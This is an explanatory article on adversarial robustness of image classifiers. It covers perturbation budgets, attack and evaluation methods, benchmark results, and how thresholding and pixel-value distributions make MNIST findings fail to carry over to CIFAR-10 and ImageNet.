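# How adversarial robustness findings depend on the dataset studied

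## The datasets, the attacks and what can be compared

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Most research on adversarial examples has dealt with image classifiers, which are neural networks that use a picture's pixel values to assign it one label from a fixed list. Changes too faint for a person to notice can make nearly every label wrong. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models that resist such attacks, includes one ordinarily trained network for comparison. That network correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered test photographs and 0.0% after an attacker has altered them.

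Most of what researchers believe about adversarial robustness comes from experiments on a few image datasets and from mathematical models simple enough to solve. Robustness varies much more between those datasets than ordinary accuracy does, so a finding from one may not hold on another.

### Budgets, norms and two kinds of accuracy

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with a different one. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Since image files usually store 256 levels, researchers often write budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 allows a pixel value to shift by up to eight levels.

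The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, calculated over all pixel values.

An attack budget of 0.1 can be enough to change a classifier's label in one norm but not in another. For example, a classifier might take an image of four pixels, (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4), add the first and third values, subtract the second and fourth, and return class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. The score is 0.3, so the classifier returns A, which we assume is correct. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can lower the first and third pixels by 0.1 and raise the other two by 0.1, which reduces the score to −0.1 and changes the label to B. That change has length 0.2 in the ℓ2 norm. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 can move each of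 the four pixels by only 0.05, which reduces the score to 0.1 and leaves the label at A.

Suppose a test set has five images, all truly of class A, with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and −0.2, and every pixel is far enough from 0 and 1 that the attacker can use the full budget. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, is 80%. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, every score can fall by 0.4, so only two images are still classified correctly and robust accuracy is 40%. At a budget of 0.05, it is 60%. A robust accuracy figure can be interpreted only if its budget and norm are given.

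For a classifier this simple, arithmetic is enough to prove that an image is safe from attack. No change within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 can lower a score by more than 0.2, so the image with a score of 0.3 is safe from every attack at that budget. Certified robustness means having a proof of this kind. The exact calculation is infeasible for real networks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, points out that it is NP-hard even for very shallow networks, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

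An attack gives an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack might break more images, and a certificate gives a lower bound. The two bounds are close for one small five-layer network on RobustBench, with 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test images provably safe and 32.64% surviving attack, though its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. More often the lower bound is well below the true figure, especially when the model was not trained to be certifiable. The robust accuracies that papers report are nearly always upper bounds.

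### How attacks and adversarial training work

A network's loss is a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct label. An attack searches for the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then shifts every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Against the four-pixel classifier, this is the strongest possible attack because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so one long step can miss the change that raises the loss most.

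Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps instead:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, xᵗ the altered image after t steps, y the correct label, θ the network's parameters, L the loss and α the step size. S is the set of changes within the budget, and Π projects the image back to one reachable by a change in S whenever a step moves it outside that limit.

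Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. At each step the trainer attacks the current batch of images afresh and then adjusts the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

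The inner maximum is the attacker's best change δ to a given image. The outer minimum is the choice of parameters that minimizes the average loss over the data distribution D after that change. If the inner maximum is exact, a small loss on an image guarantees that no allowed attack does much damage there. PGD only approximates the maximum, so how far a small loss can be trusted depends on how close PGD comes. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better.

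The conjecture assumes that the gradients are informative. Under gradient masking they aren't, so the attack misses adversarial examples and the network looks more robust than it is. The standard precaution is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses. A third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on images that the earlier attacks failed on.

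AutoAttack can still overestimate robust accuracy. For one defence on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack broke many images that the gradient-based attacks had missed, which can indicate gradient masking. When they reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

### The datasets

MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing. SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain tiny colour photographs of animals and objects, and differ mainly in how finely the labels divide them. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of those classes into nine broad kinds of animal. A synthetic distribution is one the researcher defines with a formula, such as two Gaussian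 clouds or two spheres, one per class. Researchers use synthetic distributions because they can often calculate the best robust accuracy any classifier could reach, which nobody can do for photographs.

| Dataset | Image size | Input values | Classes | Training examples | Typical pixel values | Customary ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic distributions | none | any number | usually 2 | unlimited | set by the formula | set by the researcher |
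| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | nearly all close to 0 or 1 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | black background, many greys | no settled value; often 0.1 |
| SVHN | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 73,257 | continuous, often low contrast | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | continuous | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 100 | 50,000 | continuous | 8/255 |
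| Restricted ImageNet | 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 9 | about 258,000 | continuous | no settled value; 0.005 in some studies |
| ImageNet | usually 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | continuous | 4/255 |

RobustBench set the CIFAR and ImageNet budgets, which are still in use. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses them, along with ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2.0 for ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also uses 4/255 for ImageNet.

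A perturbation budget is supposed to be small enough that an image's true label never changes, but this holds only roughly on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) showed attacked images to people in a small study and estimated that about 10% of the images no longer fitted their original label. People scored around 90%, so the realistic ceiling on robust accuracy at 8/255 is nearer 90% than 100%. The ceiling could be different for another dataset.

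### The contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) gives state-of-the-art accuracies from 2018 that differ far more between MNIST and CIFAR-10 under attack than on clean images. The best clean accuracies on the two datasets, from ordinary training, were less than 3 points apart. With PGD adversarial training, a network kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST under the strongest PGD attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The same method gave 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even though that budget is almost ten times smaller (0.3 is about 76/255).

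Pixel values may be part of the explanation. MNIST values are mostly at the two ends of the scale, and a shift of 0.3 cannot move a black pixel past the midpoint. Thresholding, which maps each pixel to one of two values at a cut-off, can therefore remove much of the attack. CIFAR-10 photographs have values all along the scale, so no cut-off separates them as easily. But the datasets also differ in colour, size and content, and we cannot tell from the two figures alone which difference matters.

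### Leading results

Robust accuracy has since risen a long way. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, from Bartoldson and colleagues, reaches 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The top CIFAR-100 model reaches 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, and lists RobustBench's top ImageNet entry at 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean.

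Some papers that are not on the leaderboard report higher figures. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on a mixture of real and computer-generated pictures. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion parameters for ImageNet, using more than a billion images from the web.

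| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | RobustBench leader | Higher published AutoAttack result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 74.97% (Wu and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% | 44.07% (Wu and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 71.0% (Wang and colleagues) |

The 62.12% on ImageNet may be too high, because it comes from a model with an add-on called MeanSparse and was measured only with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% when the attack took the add-on into account. On CIFAR-100, the same change to the attack lowered the score from 44.78% to 42.25%. A drop of a couple of points on ImageNet would not be surprising.

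### Why the figures do not line up

In the last table, the ImageNet attacker has half the budget per pixel that the CIFAR attackers have. For this reason among others, the 71.0% for ImageNet does not show that it is nearly as easy to defend as CIFAR-10 or much easier to defend than CIFAR-100.

Robust accuracy also depends on the norm used to limit the attack. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues reached 86.06% at the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5, against 74.97% at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The ℓ∞ budget allows larger changes, because shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

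Resolution further complicates the comparison. Shifting every value of a 224×224 ImageNet picture by 4/255 moves it about 6.1 in the ℓ2 norm, three and a half times as far as shifting a 32×32 picture by 8/255. Whether the extra distance helps the attacker depends on how the network uses the additional pixels, and there is no fixed conversion between resolution and budget. ImageNet models also differ in the resolution they use.

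The effect of the number of classes is easier to isolate, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size, attack budget and number of training images. Wu and colleagues' transformers had 13 points lower clean accuracy and 31 points lower robust accuracy with a hundred classes than with ten. Of the images they classified correctly without an attack, about 78% were still classified correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, and about 53% on CIFAR-100. The comparison is still imperfect, because CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class.

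Robust accuracy also depends on the model and how it was trained. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues raised it from 71.31% to 74.97% by using a larger transformer and making five times as many passes over the training data. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues beat the previous record by 11.4 points, on the same test images and with the same perturbation budget, after raising the largest model size from 200 million parameters to a billion and training on far more images. A ten-point gap between two datasets could easily come from differences in the computing power available to each research group. Robust training also usually lowers clean accuracy, and by different amounts on different datasets, which further complicates comparison.

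Evaluations also differ in the strength of their attacks and the number of images they test. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, which produced the 45.8% figure, scores 44.04% on RobustBench under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits one of AutoAttack's four attacks and tests on a quarter of the CIFAR images, and its scores are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. ImageNet evaluations commonly use 5,000 test images and sometimes 1,000. At a robust accuracy of 70%, sampling error is about ±1.3 points with 5,000 images and ±2.8 with 1,000, which is enough to reorder neighbouring entries.

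For someone who has a finding from one dataset and wants to rely on it for another, the checks run in this order:

1. Find out whether the original dataset allows a solution that others do not, as MNIST does with thresholding.
2. Change one property of the images, retrain, and see whether robustness moves.
3. If the finding is a theorem, test its assumptions on real images.
4. Measure afresh what robustness costs in clean accuracy.
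5. Vary the amount of training data.
6. If the finding explains adversarial examples by the features a network uses, repeat the experiment on other kinds of image.
7. Retest the defence or training effect on a harder dataset, with attacks at least as strong as the original ones.

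## Checking for a solution that only one dataset allows: thresholding on MNIST

A network could resist attacks on MNIST by learning what digits look like, or by exploiting the near absence of pixels that are neither black nor white. The second solution would help little on photographs. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is small enough for a person to inspect, and its first layer turned out to be a set of thresholds.

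### Inside a robust MNIST network

The network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. Most filters combine neighbouring pixels, which lets them respond to patterns such as edges.

Mądry and colleagues compared one ordinarily trained network with two adversarially trained ones that started from different random weights. In the adversarially trained networks, only 3 of the 32 first-layer filters did anything, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter cannot combine neighbouring pixels. It just multiplies each pixel value x by a constant α. The network then subtracts a constant β and replaces negative results with zero, an operation known as a ReLU:

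$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta) = \max(0,\; \alpha x - \beta)$$

If α is 1, every pixel below β comes out as 0. The first layer therefore passes on three copies of the image, each with a different cut-off. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can't make a pixel below β − ε come out as anything but 0, so changes to a dark background never reach the second layer. This is softer than full thresholding, because pixels above the cut-off keep their differences in brightness.

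The later layers were unusual too. Most second-layer weights were close to zero, and the only filters that mattered were those connected to the three working channels. The constants that the output layer adds to each digit's score differed widely, and followed a similar pattern in both adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack and that the network learned to be more cautious about predicting them.

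Adversarial training produced all of these features even though nobody specified thresholding. When the researchers built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD attacks succeeded on every test image. Some forms of first-layer thresholding are evidently not enough for robustness, although later experiments got much better results with thresholds.

### Why the pixel values matter

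The simplest version of the defence, often called binarization, turns every pixel black or white using a single cut-off at 0.5. An attack with a budget of 0.3 can push only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 across that cut-off. A pixel of 0.1, for instance, rises to at most 0.4 and still comes out black.

Few MNIST pixels lie in that range. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* that about 82% are near 0 and 8% near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. Based on those figures, the attacker can push about 59 of an image's 784 pixels across the cut-off. These pixels are mostly at the soft edges of pen strokes.

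On CIFAR-10 the usual perturbation budget is only 8/255, or about 0.03, but that can still push a mid-grey pixel of 0.49 past a threshold of 0.5. Thresholding then turns a change that nobody would notice into a jump from black to white.

As a rough calculation, suppose a classifier adds up weighted pixel values, with weights of equal size, half positive and half negative, and suppose CIFAR-10 values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without thresholding, an attacker can shift all 3,072 values by 8/255 in the harmful direction, a total change of about 96. With a threshold at 0.5, about 193 values are close enough for the attacker to push across it, and about half of those crossings would harm the classification. Each of those roughly 96 values changes by 1, so the total is again about 96. Thresholding therefore removes most of the picture's detail without weakening the attack.

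Rounding to more than two levels keeps more detail but does not weaken the attacker. Extra cut-offs put more pixels within reach and make each jump smaller in the same proportion. On MNIST, by contrast, the same calculation at a budget of 0.3 gives a total of about 130 without thresholding and 30 with it. (The first figure allows for the fact that a black pixel cannot get darker or a white one brighter.)

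Thresholding works, then, when a nearly empty stretch of pixel values is at least twice as wide as the budget and the cut-off is in the middle of it. Eykholt and colleagues proved a similar condition for whole images. Their defence stores the training images and replaces each input with the nearest stored one before classifying it. If stored images with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, and the classifier labels all of them correctly, no attack within ε of a stored image can succeed. The guarantee covers only attacks that start from stored images, and a new photograph may be far from all of them.

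### A model in which thresholding provably works

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a synthetic distribution that resembles MNIST in having only two possible pixel values, which they write as −1 and +1. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and their templates are exact opposites, θ\* and −θ\*. To draw an image, choose a class at random, then copy each pixel of its template with probability ½ + τ and flip it otherwise:

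$$x_i=\begin{cases} y\,\theta^*_i & \text{with probability } \tfrac12+\tau\\[2pt] -y\,\theta^*_i & \text{with probability } \tfrac12-\tau\end{cases}$$

They call this the Bernoulli model. A small τ means noisy images.

One training example can be enough to classify unaltered images well. With 784 pixels, as in MNIST, and τ = 0.233, each pixel matches its template about 73% of the time. A learner can use its single example as a template, with weights w = yx, and classify each new image by the sign of the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩. A new image of the same class agrees with the example on about 61% of pixels, and an image of the other class on about 39%. Over 784 pixels, these shares typically vary by only a couple of percentage points, so the classifier is nearly always right. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 1%, with high probability over the choice of example.

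An attacker changes the picture. A linear classifier, one that takes a weighted sum of the pixels, gets an image right under every ℓ∞ attack of size ε only if

$$y\,\langle w, x\rangle \;>\; \varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The left side is the score for the correct class. The right side is the most an attacker can subtract from that score, as with the four-pixel classifier earlier. ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the example, the average score is about 170 and the attacker can remove 784ε, so a budget of ε = 0.22 is enough to fool the classifier on a typical image. The classifier is weak because about 27% of its weights have the wrong sign. These weights lower the score, and the attacker can exploit them as easily as the correct ones.

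More examples correct the weights, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that a linear classifier needs many of them. Its expected error under attack is at least ½ − γ, for any γ between 0 and ½, whenever the number of examples n satisfies

$$n \;\le\; c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\gamma^2 d}{\log(d/\gamma)}$$

where d is the number of pixels and c a constant. The bound applies for budgets below 3τ, with τ itself shrinking as d^(−1/4), the noise level at which one example is just enough for clean accuracy. For budgets near τ, the number required grows roughly as √d. Above 3τ no amount of data is enough, because every linear classifier then gets at least a sixth of images wrong under attack. In the 784-pixel example, even a classifier that knew the true template would fail on a typical image at a budget of about 0.47.

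Thresholding removes the problem by rounding each pixel to −1 or +1 according to its sign. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget below 1 cannot change any pixel's sign, so rounding restores the original image exactly, and the classifier learned from one example keeps its 1% error. Black and white are 2 apart on this scale, so MNIST's usual budget of 0.3 corresponds to 0.6. Even the best-informed linear classifier in the example could not withstand an attack of that size, but thresholding undoes it.

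The proof depends on pixels having exactly two values. Schmidt and colleagues showed that if each class follows a Gaussian distribution instead, every classifier, linear or not, needs extra data. Because MNIST is only approximately two-valued, they also tested the idea on real images.

### Adding thresholding to real networks

Schmidt et al. (2018) replaced the first convolutional layer with a fixed one that outputs two copies of the image, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)), and trained the network on MNIST subsets of various sizes. With this layer, the network needed far fewer images to reach a given robust accuracy. Even with ordinary training, the network came close to the best published robustness of the time at a perturbation budget of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, they found no significant difference between networks with thresholding filters and the standard architecture.

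This is better evidence than inspecting the filters, because the researchers changed the layer and measured the result. The original network could already have learned these filters, so the change only removed the need to learn thresholding from the data.

Thresholding worked here, whereas the hand-built network of Mądry and colleagues failed completely. The size of the budget may explain some of the difference, since 0.1 is a third of the usual MNIST budget. A ReLU layer also protects only dark pixels. With ε = 0.3, the first copy still outputs 0 for a black pixel after an attack, but darkening a white pixel from 1 to 0.7 changes the output from 0.7 to 0.4.

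Full binarization protects pixels with values near either 0 or 1. Eykholt and colleagues binarized the input at a cut-off of 0.5 before passing it to the same architecture, and compared networks with and without this step. The adversarial training used attacks of size 0.3.

| MNIST network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.17% | 0% | 0% |
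| Ordinary training, binarized input | 98.93% | 74.64% | 64.11% |
| Adversarial training | 98.04% | 89.72% | 34.88% |
| Adversarial training, binarized input | 99.29% | about 91% | 87.13% |

Binarizing the images, which takes one line of preprocessing, recovered more than four-fifths of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. A network trained normally on binarized images reached 80% robust accuracy in about 2.9 minutes, while adversarial training without binarization took 96 minutes. Adding binarization to adversarial training cut the time needed to reach 90% from 273 minutes to about 19.

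The last column is perhaps more revealing. When the budget rose by 0.05, the adversarially trained network lost more than half its accuracy and fell well below the binarized network, which was trained without attacks. A defence can therefore look much more robust than it is if it is tested only at the budget used in training.

The 74.64% is probably somewhat too high. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested their own binarized network with more attacks, and its accuracy was 64% at the same budget. The two networks differed, so the additional attacks may not explain the whole gap.

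### What happens under other norms

Schott and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' published network under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes. They compared the network with an ordinary one, a binarized one and two versions of their own design, analysis by synthesis (ABS). ABS learns a separate generative model of each digit and chooses the digit whose model best accounts for the image.

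| MNIST network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ2 1.5 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary, binarized input | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained (ℓ∞) | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS, binarized input | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Adversarial training protected the network well against attacks in the norm it was trained on, but little against attacks in other norms. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half the test images, compared with nine pixels for the ordinary network. Under ℓ2, the median size of the smallest successful attack was 1.4, slightly above the ordinary network's 1.1.

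Schott and colleagues concluded that the adversarially trained network does not perform much better than simple binarization. That conclusion depends on the measure. The median successful ℓ∞ attack had size 0.34 for both networks, but at a budget of 0.3 the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 24 points higher. That network was trained on attacks within that budget, and its accuracy drops steeply just beyond it.

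Thresholding fails under ℓ2 because an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is too small to raise a black pixel to a cut-off of 0.5. But an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 can raise nine black pixels to the cut-off at once, since √(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5, and many more if they start out grey. An ℓ0 attacker with a budget of twelve pixels can turn any twelve from black to white.

The two ABS rows show the trade-off most clearly. Binarizing the input raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 8% to 77% but lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 80% to 39%. The binarized version also rescaled each digit's score, but by no more than 6%, which is unlikely to explain changes this large.

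### Gradient masking on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues had tried ℓ2 attacks on their MNIST network, and it seemed to resist them well. With PGD, the median successful perturbation had an ℓ2 norm above 5. Schott and colleagues reduced the median to 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves towards the original, checking at each step only that the predicted label is still wrong.

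Thresholding can explain why PGD did so badly. Below the cut-off, max(0, αx − β) is flat, so the gradient with respect to a black pixel is zero and a gradient-based attack leaves the pixel alone. This makes no difference to an ℓ∞ attacker who could not raise the pixel past the cut-off anyway. An ℓ2 attacker could raise it that far, but the zero gradient does not show that doing so would help.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, tested MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with PGD, which uses gradients, and the Boundary Attack, which does not. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, their MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 68.8% accuracy under PGD but only 18.2% under the Boundary Attack. PGD was the stronger attack on an MNIST network trained against ℓ2 attacks, where accuracy was 69.2% under PGD and 81.4% under the Boundary Attack.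 It was also stronger on the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, where the figures were 59.0% and 65.5% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

The contrast was even greater in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network kept 61.8% accuracy under PGD but 5.3% under the Pointwise Attack. This attack adds random black and white specks until the network makes a mistake, then restores as many pixels as it can while the network still gets the image wrong.

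Maini and colleagues found single-weight thresholding filters in the first layer of their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, but none in the networks trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2 alone. The presence of these filters correlated strongly with weakness against gradient-free attacks. Masked gradients can also have other causes. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against ℓ1 PGD had 69.1% accuracy under that attack but 8.4% under the gradient-free Pointwise Attack.

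Maini and colleagues found no consistent relation between the number of thresholding filters in a network and either gradient masking or final robustness. Some networks with more of these filters withstood gradient-free attacks better than networks with fewer. Finding the filters is a reason to run more attacks, but their number is not a measure of how misleading the network's gradients are.

The same paper shows how easily masking can mislead researchers choosing a training method. Maini and colleagues tried to make MNIST networks robust in all three norms at once. One method, MAX, runs three separate PGD attacks on each image and trains on the most damaging result. Across a wide range of settings, nearly all their networks, whether trained with MAX or another method, kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient-based attacks. After they added one gradient-free attack to the test, only a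 tenth of the MAX settings gave more than 40% accuracy.

Their own method chooses the most damaging norm at every step of one combined attack. On MNIST, a network trained with it kept 58.4% accuracy against all the attacks together, compared with 3.7% for the ℓ∞-trained network. But accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks alone fell from 90.3% to 62.7%, while on CIFAR-10 it fell from 50.7% to 48.0%. The comparison is loose because the budgets in the three norms are not equally demanding on the two datasets. Still, the larger fall on MNIST is what one would expect if much of the ℓ∞ robustness there came from a solution that does not help against attacks in other norms.

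### Changes that thresholding hides

A thresholding network also discards some changes that should affect its output. A person can see a grey stroke of value 0.45 on a black background, but a cut-off at 0.5 deletes it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a 1 and a 4 can become identical in this way. No classifier placed after the cut-off could then tell them apart.

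They then altered MNIST digits to resemble other digits while staying within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. In 21% of cases, people agreed that the digit had changed. On those images, networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks matched the human label less than 5% of the time. A budget of 0.3 can therefore change what some MNIST images show, and a network that never changed its answer within that budget would be wrong about them.

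### Running the check on another dataset

The check starts with a histogram of the pixel values, to find a nearly empty stretch at least twice as wide as the attack budget ε. The cut-off goes in the middle of that stretch, and the values to count are those within ε of it. A comparison between datasets should use the same budget for both. At 8/255, about 0.8% of MNIST's values are within ε of a cut-off at 0.5, compared with about 6% of evenly spread values. With each dataset's usual budget the difference disappears, because about 7.5% of MNIST's values are within 0.3 of the cut-off. Thresholding still helps on MNIST at that budget, because without it the attacker could also make large changes to all the other pixels.

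The next step is to train an ordinary network on thresholded images and attack it. The gradient of a hard cut-off is zero almost everywhere, so the attack has to replace the cut-off with a smooth approximation, as Eykholt and colleagues did in their adversarial training. If a defence barely beats this baseline, it may have added little beyond thresholding. If the baseline works on the original dataset but fails on the new one, the defence may well fail there too.

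Dataset-specific solutions can exploit features other than pixel values, so the baseline should suit the data. For traffic signs, Eykholt and colleagues used a simple colour detector. They attacked a classifier with a budget of 8 brightness levels to make it mistake stop signs for blue or yellow signs, and the detector still detected red in more than 93% of the successful attacks. Those attacks had not targeted the detector, however. When tested directly against changes of that size, it was stable on only about 75% of stop signs, which shows that baselines, like defences, need to be tested with attacks aimed at them.

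The next check is to attack the defence under norms it was not trained on. A defence trained against ℓ∞ attacks can be tested with ℓ2 attacks and with ℓ0 attacks, which change only a few pixels. Some drop in robustness is normal, but an adversarially trained network that does worse than an undefended one, as the MNIST network did under ℓ0, has probably learned a narrow solution.

The final check is to run a gradient-free attack with several restarts in every norm, including the one used in training. Maini and colleagues found that up to ten restarts lowered measured accuracy by 5 to 10 points across their networks. If the gradient-free attack breaks many images that PGD missed, that suggests gradient masking.

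## Changing one property of the images and retraining

A histogram can show that thresholding suits one dataset and not another, but not how much of the difference in robustness comes from pixel values rather than from the datasets' other differences. To find out, Ding and colleagues altered the pixel values of each dataset while keeping the pictures readable. They trained new networks on the altered images and attacked those networks on altered test images. They retrained because a network trained on the original images might fail simply because the altered test images were unfamiliar.

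### What an invertible map leaves unchanged

Suppose an invertible map T transforms every image. If h is the best possible classifier for the original images, a classifier that applies T⁻¹ and then h makes the same mistakes on the transformed images. The lowest achievable clean error, known as the Bayes error, is therefore unchanged. Robust error, however, can change, because T can move images of different classes closer together while the attacker's budget stays fixed. For example, if T halves the contrast of every image, an attack of 8/255 on the transformed images has the same effect as an attack of 16/255 on the originals.

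Ding and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which each of an input's d values is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The class depends only on whether the first value exceeds ½. An attacker can change the class only when that value is within ε of ½, which is the case for a fraction 2ε of inputs. With a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255, that is about 6% of inputs.

In the new problem, the class depends on whether the sum of all the values exceeds d/2. This boundary also splits the inputs into two equal halves, so an invertible map can carry the old problem onto the new one and leave the data evenly spread. A perfect classifier exists for both problems, but in the new one the attacker can make use of every value. With 3,072 values, as in a CIFAR image, shifting each by 8/255 changes the sum by about 96. The sum has a standard deviation of 16 (each value has variance 1/12, and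 3,072/12 is 16²). The attacker can therefore push any input within about six standard deviations of the boundary across it, which covers all but a few inputs in a billion.

The bound that Ding and colleagues prove is looser but needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution of sums:

$$\text{robust error} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

Here it gives at least 91.7%. The proof puts an upper bound on the average squared distance from an input to the boundary, then uses Markov's inequality to bound the share of inputs farther away than ε√d, the greatest distance an attack can cover.

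So a low clean error does not guarantee a low robust error, even for an ideal classifier. The example is weak evidence about photographs, because their pixel values are far from evenly spread and a map between the two problems could scramble a picture beyond recognition. The maps used in the experiments distort images much less.

### Smoothing MNIST and saturating CIFAR-10

To make MNIST images more like photographs, Ding and colleagues blurred each digit with an averaging filter, then kept the brighter of the original and blurred values at each pixel. The strokes stay white and gain a grey halo, which widens as the filter gets larger.

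To make CIFAR-10 more like MNIST, they pushed its values towards 0 and 1 with an operation they call saturation:

$$\hat{x}^{(p)}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sgn}(2x-1)\,\lvert 2x-1\rvert^{2/p}$$

Level p = 2 leaves the image unchanged. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16, and at level ∞ every value in each colour channel is 0 or 1. Levels below 2 pull values towards mid-grey.

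For each version of a dataset, they trained one network normally and another adversarially, using the same architecture and settings for every version of that dataset. The attack was PGD, with 40 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and 10 steps and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
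|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarized | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed, filter width 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed, filter width 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
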